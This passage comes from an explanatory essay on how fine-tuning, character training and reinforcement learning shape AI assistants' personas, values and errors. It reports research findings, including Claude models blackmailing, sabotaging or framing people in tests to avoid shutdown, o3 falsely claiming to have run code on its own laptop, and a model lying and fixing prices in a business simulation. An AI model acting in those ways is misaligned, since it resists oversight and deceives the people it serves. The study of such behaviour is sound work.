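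To test how lasting the change was, the researchers had the original assistant answer a question, then had the trained one continue after the request "Tell me more". The first answer encourages the trained model to continue in the voice of an ordinary helpful assistant. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the second answer. Its score, where 1 is perfect, measures how well the trained model kept its persona.

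| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Telling the model to stop role-playing easily broke personas set only by a system prompt. Character training changed the manner of answers more than their content. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style.

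The researchers also measured which traits the models preferred. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge inferred its choice from the answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Maiya and colleagues attribute the increase to character training, but the three students also had the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, and may have picked up its manner along with the constitution. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as judges can make such results circular. Training the models on the same constitution with a different teacher would help separate the two influences.

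They report little loss of ability except in the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. Llama with that persona fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on a broad test of knowledge. There were some smaller losses elsewhere. For example, Qwen with a persona meant to be ethical and honest fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

### Examples that give reasons

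A description can also supply the reasons for an assistant's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests found that AI models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's newer tests gave Claude a goal and a chance to achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

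The team first tried ordinary demonstrations. Claude wrote thousands of similar scenarios and responses, and a filter kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

Next, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses and removed them before training, as in context distillation. The instructions described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both datasets, but it discussed its values more often in the new responses, while in the earlier ones it tended to ignore the opportunity to misbehave. The difference in rates remained when the team repeated some comparisons with datasets of equal size.

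The persona selection model would predict this difference. A response that only completes the task could come from an honest assistant, or from one that didn't notice the opportunity for sabotage or feared getting caught. A response that explains why sabotage would be wrong is much stronger evidence of an honest assistant.

In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and asked for advice, so the assistant itself faced no temptation. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in the prompt. With 3 million tokens, this dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The effect of training on these answers therefore depended heavily on how closely they followed the constitution.

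Training on temptation scenarios also risks improving behavior only in cases that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents without user or assistant turns, then on a small set of ordinary chats. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behaved well. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a direct comparison, models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chat. The team suspects that a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts can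 teach the model to make things up, whereas the model has already learned many facts from documents.

About 12,000 of the stories described how a character thought through a difficult situation, including how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding them lowered misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues had found fiction much less useful, but their stories were mostly plot and scenery. The Anthropic stories included more of the character's reasons, which may explain the difference, though the team isn't sure whether just any story about a kind AI would have worked.

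The evidence comes from a company testing its own models in a limited set of invented situations, and its researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also found that after training on the documents, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, so it had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

### Who decides the character

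When a student model copies a teacher model's answers, the people who built the teacher have already made most decisions about the student's character. The teacher's developer chose how cautious, warm or talkative its assistant should be, and its labellers added their own ideas of good service. The student's developer chooses the teacher and the prompts, and can delete answers it dislikes. But it may miss unwanted traits, especially if the teacher's developer never published the rules behind the answers. Students of the same few teachers may also have a narrower range of styles and opinions.

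With a written description, the student's developer makes more of these decisions and can state them openly. Anthropic's current constitution is 20,000 words long, and the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell*). Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules the company might have written. This leaves many particular decisions to the model. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes how the finished assistant should behave. Lambert considers that easier to check, because outsiders can compare the text with what the assistant does, though he thinks the two approaches are becoming more alike.

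A model still has to turn the description into conversations, and its output reflects tendencies from its own training. GLM 4.5 Air generated what a loving assistant would write about steroids, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answers best fitted Anthropic's constitution. The people who write the description can correct these choices by reading the results and revising the text, as Maiya and colleagues did after testing early versions of their models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work a company does. Lambert points out that one company may train its model carefully on a mediocre description while another publishes an excellent one and barely follows it.

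## Errors that come from imitating people

The people who write the examples use knowledge and experience that the network lacks. A labeller can look up a date, remember last summer, or sense that a stranger needs a blunt answer, but only the finished reply goes into the training file. Unlike the small slips that compound over a long reply, the resulting errors would occur even if the network copied its examples perfectly.

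### Answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to make things up. In one of his two examples, reported by The Decoder, the training data contain a question about the genre of Star Wars and the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model has already learned this fact from text about the film, the example teaches it to answer from what it has learned. The other example is a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If *Solo* never appeared in the base model's training data, even a correct answer teaches the model to name a film whether or not it has learned of one.

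The AI researcher Leo Gao had already described the general problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A model that imitates someone who knows more than it does becomes overconfident, and one that imitates someone who knows less becomes underconfident.

A made-up example shows how this follows from the training loss. Labellers can find the answer to 95% of questions about small towns and write "I don't know" for the rest, while the model can answer only 40% of the questions correctly. Whether the labellers answer a question doesn't depend on whether the model can answer it correctly, so the model fits the data best by answering 95% of the time. It gets 60% of those answers wrong, so it makes a false statement in response to 57% of the questions.

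Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that a network trained on an unfamiliar answer might memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or might generalise and learn to answer without knowing. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. The argument also applies to a student model trained on a teacher model's answers. The student would learn to invent facts that the teacher knew but it doesn't, and to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't.

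One commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning all the parameters could teach the model the new fact, as pre-training does. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, supervised models hallucinated less than models trained further on human feedback. A third replied that the difference was modest and appeared only in the largest model. Settling the matter required an experiment that varied how much of the training data a model already knew.

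### An experiment with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's base model PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To test the model's knowledge, they asked each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions.

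They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When half the facts were unknown, the model learned the known ones faster. Its accuracy on new questions was highest after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, and its accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

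Across all the training sets, a simple formula predicted accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns all of them, the formula gives a fall of 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the measured fall. The unknown facts did harm only once the model had learned them, since removing them from the training data made almost no difference at the best stopping point but a large difference after 50 passes.

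The damage went beyond what Schulman's argument predicts, which is bluffing where the model has no answer. When training stopped early, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best, but after 50 passes through the training data that fell to 55.8%. A model that had only learned to bluff would still have answered these questions correctly. Long training may have overwritten some of what the model knew. Gekhman and colleagues think it more likely that the model learned to give answers without relying on its knowledge, because the harm spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded something. But general damage to the network could also have caused the harm to spread.

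Stopping training early and leaving out unknown facts both reduced the problem. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results for the training set in which half the facts were unknown, as shares of all test questions. These shares are calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of questions the model answered.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
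|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new answers cut errors by more than half, though the model also declined to answer some questions it would have got right. Labellers can't easily write such data because they can't see what the model knows. Sorting the questions took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million runs of the model, and anyone using another model would have to sort them again. They tested only one model, and only on short answers. They say their method would need changes for long replies, which may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Still, they report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 applied the idea by keeping their SFT examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

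### Errors that begin in pre-training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that such errors begin in pre-training, before any labeller is involved, and would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes.

The proof turns a language model into a judge of true and false statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no judge can reliably recognise a correct one that it has never seen. A model that can't recognise correct statements can't reliably produce them either:

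$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the judge is mistaken on an even mixture of true and false statements. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of errors, and is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to keep it small. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

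A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on for the fact that it often doesn't. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and deducting points for wrong answers to match. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. A model that has probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

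$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so it should abstain. In 2023, Goldberg had already suggested a similar reward for reinforcement learning, with a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining, and a strongly negative one for errors.

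The two explanations overlap. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman's experiment without disputing it, and pre-training is also imitation. A person who writes an obituary knows the date of birth, but the network learns to write such dates even when it has not learned the correct ones. SFT then trains it to imitate an assistant that nearly always answers. The practical disagreement is over whether developers should change the training examples or the tests.

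Neither side has measured how much its cause contributes to the errors of a finished assistant. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls his work with Kalai "entirely theoretical". Gekhman's experiment measured an effect directly, but the harm appeared after many passes through the data, and some developers have recently made only two. With so few passes, unfamiliar facts probably do little direct damage, though the assistant can still pick up the habit of always answering.

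Schulman proposed training first on demonstrations in which the assistant expresses doubt, questions a premise or admits a mistake, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He saw a weakness in the second step, because human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a labeller may lack the information to check a claim.

### A body and a past

People also know things from personal experience. If a labeller answers a cooking question with "I tried this last week and it worked", a model that learns to write the same sentence will be making a false claim, even if the labeller's was true.

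Marks and colleagues collected several claims of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned "our bodies" and "our biology" as well as "our ancestors" when it wrote about sugar. The Claude model that told a customer about its navy blazer had promised to deliver products in person. They also cite a 2025 study by Chowdhury and colleagues, which found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and blamed errors on mishandling the machine, such as failing to copy out a number that had wrapped onto a second line.

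Phrases like "our ancestors" are weak evidence that a model is portraying a human speaker, because people who write about evolution often use them and the model could just be copying the wording. The claims about the blazer and the laptop are stronger evidence because they are false statements about the speaker's own life.

Any stage of training could produce such claims. People wrote most of the pre-training text, and they often mention their clothes, computers and childhoods in it. Labellers may mention their own experiences in demonstrations, and a teacher model may pass on similar remarks. Later training could reward a model for claiming to have run code if the grader can't check whether it did.

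Marks and colleagues think pre-training is the main cause. Their best evidence is emotional language, which nothing they know of in Claude's post-training would directly encourage. In other models, such language can accompany poor performance, so training for success is unlikely to teach it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, for example, its reasoning tended to get worse. The steering experiment in which Qwen introduced itself as a human software developer also suggests that models can readily produce human life stories without training on new examples.

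This doesn't rule out the other causes. A few first-person demonstrations might make the network draw on a human life story when it replies as an assistant. And unlike panic, o3's claim to have used a laptop could have been useful in training, because an answer is more convincing when the model says it has checked it. One way to separate the causes would be to train two copies of a base model, with every mention of personal experience removed from one copy's SFT data, and count claims of personal experience after each stage. If these claims appeared equally often in both copies, the demonstrations would not be the cause. If they first appeared during reinforcement learning, the reward would be the most likely cause.

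Filtering the demonstrations is also the simplest remedy. LIMA dropped first-person answers from Stack Exchange, which would have removed many personal anecdotes. Examples about the assistant's identity, such as those Ai2 wrote for Olmo, teach the model what to say when a user asks who made it. They may help less with an answer about sugar, where the assistant's identity doesn't come up.

### Advice without the judgement behind it

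Good advice depends on a judgement about the person asking that the reply rarely states. Kumar, Vold and colleagues studied whether models vary their advice as people do, and whether imitation can teach them to (*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, 2026). They collected 1,280 situations from Reddit forums on subjects such as marriage, debt and depression, along with the top-rated comment on each. An AI judge scored every reply on whether it comforted or challenged the person, and on whether it helped them see their situation clearly and make their own decision. The researchers used the scores to sort replies into five "personas", which here means the approach taken in a single reply.

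| Persona | Typical reply |
|---|---|
| Healer | Supports the person and helps them think |
| Stoic | Challenges the person and helps them think |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical instructions |
| Enabler | Comforts without helping them think |
| Doomer | Challenges harshly and offers no way forward |

The judge classed 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. People adapted their replies to the situation. In a forum on domestic violence, 26% of their replies were something other than Healer, compared with 93% for posts in which Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong.

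The size of the gap depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano, the judge used here, exactly matched a researcher's score only 46.8% of the time on the second scale. Two other AI judges classed 55% to 92% of the models' replies as Healer, and about 14% of the human ones. The Healer category also includes replies with a neutral tone, so not all Healer replies are reassuring. But the models were more uniform than people according to every judge.

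Kumar and colleagues then tried the obvious remedy, which was to train a model on human advice. They fine-tuned three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. One learned the human replies alone, another learned a short plan before each reply, and the third learned a rationale that the researchers had reconstructed from the reply. To measure variety, they used the effective number of personas,

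$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)\right)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of replies with persona $c$. It is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. Imitation raised it from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies.

The new variety included a lot of bad advice. When the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitators' replies were Doomer. When it was Healer, 27% to 31% were Enabler, compared with 12.5% for the original model. The human replies in the test set had similar proportions. Of the 1,652 replies, 435 were Doomer and 199 were Stoic, so 69% of the challenging ones were unconstructive, and 24% of the comforting ones were Enabler. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it from a model that had learned when people challenge or comfort but not what makes either helpful, and so copied the proportions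 in the data.

In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked replies from the original model, the three imitators and two versions of the original with extra prompting. They placed each imitator above the original in 23% to 26% of rankings, whether judging what the person would want to hear now or what would help in the longer term. On seven-point scales, they rated the imitators 1.47 to 1.60 points lower for truth and accountability and 1.06 to 1.20 points higher for potential harm. The raters didn't see the human replies, so their ratings can't be used to tell whether the imitators were worse than the people they copied.

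A basic limit of imitation is that people usually don't explain in a comment why it suits the reader, and the loss rewards copying a cruel reply as much as a kind one. Reddit votes don't solve this, because readers may upvote confidence or wit. Reconstructing the reasons afterwards didn't help much either, since the model trained on them did about as badly as the others. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with responses that explained their reasons, but Claude had written the reasoning and the response together.

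The original model may already have had some of the missing judgement. A simple classifier using the network's internal state just before a reply was 65.4% accurate, averaged over the three categories, at predicting whether the situation called for support, challenge or practical help. The model's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. After training on human replies alone, the classifier's accuracy rose slightly to 67.8%, while the replies' accuracy fell to 23.4%. The result has two limits. "Right" here means a constructive version of what the human did, and a classifier that used only the network's first representation of the words reached 59.9%, so much of the information was in the wording of the post.

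Kumar and colleagues had better results when they kept the human's approach and let the model choose its own words. For each situation, Olmo wrote three replies unaided and three with the reconstructed rationale in its prompt. An AI judge picked the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, and the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on it without the rationale. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies per round, and the judge scored them for tone, understanding, truthfulness, harm and unnecessary length without seeing the human's reply. Of the 13 training methods compared, this two-stage method gave the best combination of approach and quality, according to AI judges. When a challenge was warranted, the model challenged people almost as often as the models trained to imitate human replies did (51.0% of cases, compared with 52.6% to 55.5%). When it wasn't, the model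 did so about half as often as they did.

A second group of 159 raters compared this model with the original and two other trained versions. They ranked it above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate appeal and 56.3% for longer-term help. The gain is modest and can't be compared directly with the imitators' results, because the raters and the choices were different. The raters were also judging strangers' problems, so neither study shows whether anyone's life improved. The human raters scored the new model's potential for harm 0.21 points higher than the original's, although the AI judges had rated it lower. Since one of those judges had supplied the reward, the training did not discourage whatever harm the human raters saw.

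## What later training keeps

Preference training starts from the model that SFT produced. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. Most of these replies came from supervised models, so the labellers were largely choosing between versions of an assistant that already imitated their demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which scores replies. If one reply scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that labellers will prefer it is about 73%.

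### The penalty for moving away

In the next step, the supervised model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pre-training}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term, $r(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model makes its replies more likely than the supervised model did. Averaged over the model's own replies, it is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the supervised model. The reward model copies the labellers' judgement imperfectly, so without the penalty the model may learn to give replies that score well but aren't good. The last term continues next-token prediction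 on pre-training text, with weight $\gamma$. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation.

Without the last term, the best possible model for a given prompt satisfies

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the supervised model has two replies to the question about freezing cooked rice (the numbers here are invented). It gives the labellers' usual short reply 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it praises the question and adds a list of five tips. The reward model scores this second reply one point higher.

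| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Usual reply | Reply with praise and tips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 94% |

The two replies are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.46. Above that, the reply that follows the labellers' habit is more likely, and below it, the reply that the reward model scores higher is. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a reply that the supervised model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

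The penalty protects common habits better than rare ones. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one SFT minimises, so it mainly penalises outputs the supervised model is unlikely to produce. In the example of the rude poem about a landlord, one labeller in ten refused. A model that stops refusing and keeps the other openings in the same proportions has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gain of little more than 0.05 points in average reward would outweigh the penalty for never refusing.

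InstructGPT's labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a prompt, the supervised model, and then the models trained with reinforcement learning. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour trying to write the best one. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had written none of the training data, had similar preferences. These 2022 results show that labellers liked the replies more after each stage, but not whether this was because the model's character had changed or because its answers had improved.

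### Which stage sets the character

Kumar and colleagues tracked one trait across the released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They counted how many replies to 1,652 requests for advice were "Healer" replies, which support the person and help them think.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Healer replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After SFT | 70.2% |
| After DPO | 78.2% |
| Final Instruct model | 74.0% |

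About 42% of the human replies to the same requests were Healer, so the base model was less reassuring than people and the supervised model was much more reassuring. Of the total rise of 47 points, 43 came before preference training. Those 43 points may not all come from Instruct's own SFT examples, though, because its SFT started from Olmo 3 Think, which had already been through SFT.

The exact percentages depend on GPT-5.4-nano, which judged these replies. Two other AI judges also found that the Healer share rose after post-training, but only GPT-5.4-nano found that the replies became less varied overall. It also found that the versions matched the approach of the human reply to each request little better than chance, so the extra reassurance did not go especially to the people human advisers had reassured.

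Political and moral opinions follow a similar pattern. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, then asked them 550 questions on 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. After SFT on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

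Preference training on two popular datasets then changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but some were substantial. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO, the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Most changes were smaller. The researchers attribute this to the datasets, whose better and worse replies tend to differ in length or tone but seldom in the opinion they express, so training on them does little to change a model's opinions.

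To test this, they generated pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, with opposite opinions in each pair, and trained models to prefer one side. With PPO, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration didn't change when the training favoured support, and fell by only 2 points when it favoured opposition. Lowering $\beta$ allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. DPO greatly strengthened support when the data favoured it, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. So whether an opinion survives depends on the preference data and the training method as well as on SFT.

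Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also provides some evidence from a large commercial model. The researchers applied Gemini's SFT data to a model that had only been pre-trained. They were surprised to find that most of the properties they cared about for safety seemed to come from pre-training and SFT together rather than from later stages. They don't claim that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

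A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examines three traits that this SFT-only Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. None of these traits can require reinforcement learning, since this model had none. But deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, so the cause isn't always visible in the examples.

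### How far each method moves a model

SFT can pull a model towards text it would rarely have written, whereas reinforcement learning works with replies the model already produces. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and rewarded the reinforcement learning models only for success, with no divergence penalty. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely fell. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their earlier abilities.

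This can happen even without a penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in a terse style 40% of the time and in a chatty style 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can remove the errors and keep the two styles in proportion, at 80% terse and 20% chatty. The divergence from the original model is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69. SFT on correct solutions that are all chatty also removes the errors, but it makes the model chatty 100% of the time, with a divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

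Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's own answers, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which SFT can also do with well-chosen examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It attributes the difference to the direction of the divergence that each method minimises, and finds in a simplified model that SFT can cause less forgetting if the starting model has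 only one typical kind of answer.

Studies of the network's internal state support this. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning by training Qwen and Llama models on identical data. SFT quickly introduced many new features, while reinforcement learning largely kept the original ones and changed them gradually. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly made a model more likely to write formatting such as step breaks and answer markers. Steering the base model with the corresponding features recovered about 80% of the improvement.

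A trait taught by SFT can survive later training that doesn't reward it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used SFT to make a Qwen model reason in Greek, then rewarded it for accuracy but not for staying in Greek. After 16,000 attempts, 98.2% of its reasoning was in Greek, slightly more than before. The paper reports one run of each version and notes that earlier work on other models found the opposite.

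Staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model keeps its character. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned assistants on school maths problems, most settings kept the divergence below 0.3 per token. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that allows a total of up to 30. Switching completely to a character that the model had given a one in 1,024 chance adds at most $\ln 1024$, or about 6.9, to the divergence over the whole reply, so a model could change character and still stay well below 0.3 per token. In the same experiments, scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew.

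### Rewards that changed the assistant

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

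Replies written with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other replies. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to replies with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written replies as SFT data can strengthen such habits, and it found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Later training can therefore change an assistant's style and, through its replies, the examples that its successor imitates.

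Developers also use reinforcement learning to keep a persona stable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on handwritten and model-written examples that introduce the assistant as Beam. The company then used reinforcement learning on ordinary questions about the model's identity and on attempts to change that identity, and another model scored the answers.

The starting persona can still influence what a reward does. Kumar and colleagues trained a model in two stages, first with SFT and then with a reward for good advice. It challenged people in 51.0% of the cases that called for it, compared with 39.5% after SFT alone and 28.6% with only the reward. The two-stage model had more training in total, so the comparison isn't exact, but the reward evidently built on the approach SFT had taught.

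### Much more reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used small models or short training runs, and the main dispute is whether an assistant's training will keep using the characters its network already has when reinforcement learning grows far larger. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic point to networks that started from random parameters and learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy. Those networks' pursuit of victory can't come from a persona learned in pre-training.

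Later training may keep personas because reusing them is easier than building something new, as long as a capable person might behave in the way being rewarded. Training could stop favouring personas if it required behaviour that no person has shown. Anthropic's researchers give the examples of interpreting genomic data directly and running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But they add that each generation of assistants leaves more text about AI for the next to learn from, so future networks may start with a fuller idea of an AI character that fits such work. They think the persona selection model could plausibly remain as useful as it is now or become much less useful.

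If a persona still determines the model's behaviour after later training, bad behaviour should have recognisable motives, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and the network should represent them much as it represents the same motives in human characters. Changing the examples and stories that define the assistant should still change its behaviour, even after long reinforcement learning. If training instead produces goals separate from any persona, those goals should reflect whatever earned reward. They should persist when the model plays a different character and might appear in text outside any conversation, and better stories about kind assistants would do little to remove them.

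The same behaviour often fits both accounts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It might have been portraying a ruthless manager, or training might have given the network a tendency to maximise whatever number it is asked to. Training could also keep the character but gradually alter it until it resembled nobody in the pre-training data, for example by stretching its idea of honesty to allow a convenient omission.

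*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if a persona remained in control, an assistant that becomes far more capable than people won't develop the values people would eventually reach, because it doesn't learn and grow as they do. On this view, a persona's good behavior at today's level of ability is little evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave. A defender could answer that the persona only has to remain honest and open to correction, but would then have to show that those traits survive the extra training.

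Looking inside the network could help settle whether a persona controls its behavior. Researchers could train a detector on cases where a character knowingly lies, then apply it to a heavily trained assistant that misleads users. The detector should respond if the assistant is portraying a liar, but it might miss a network that has switched to a less informed character, as in the 2024 Olympics example.

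## Whose values and styles are copied

On 29 November 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to someone who had suggested asking an AI how to run a government. He wrote that language models learn mostly by imitating human labellers, so a user who consults one is really "asking the average data labeler" (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he added that one might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 to research the question for half an hour while following the company's 100 pages of labelling instructions.

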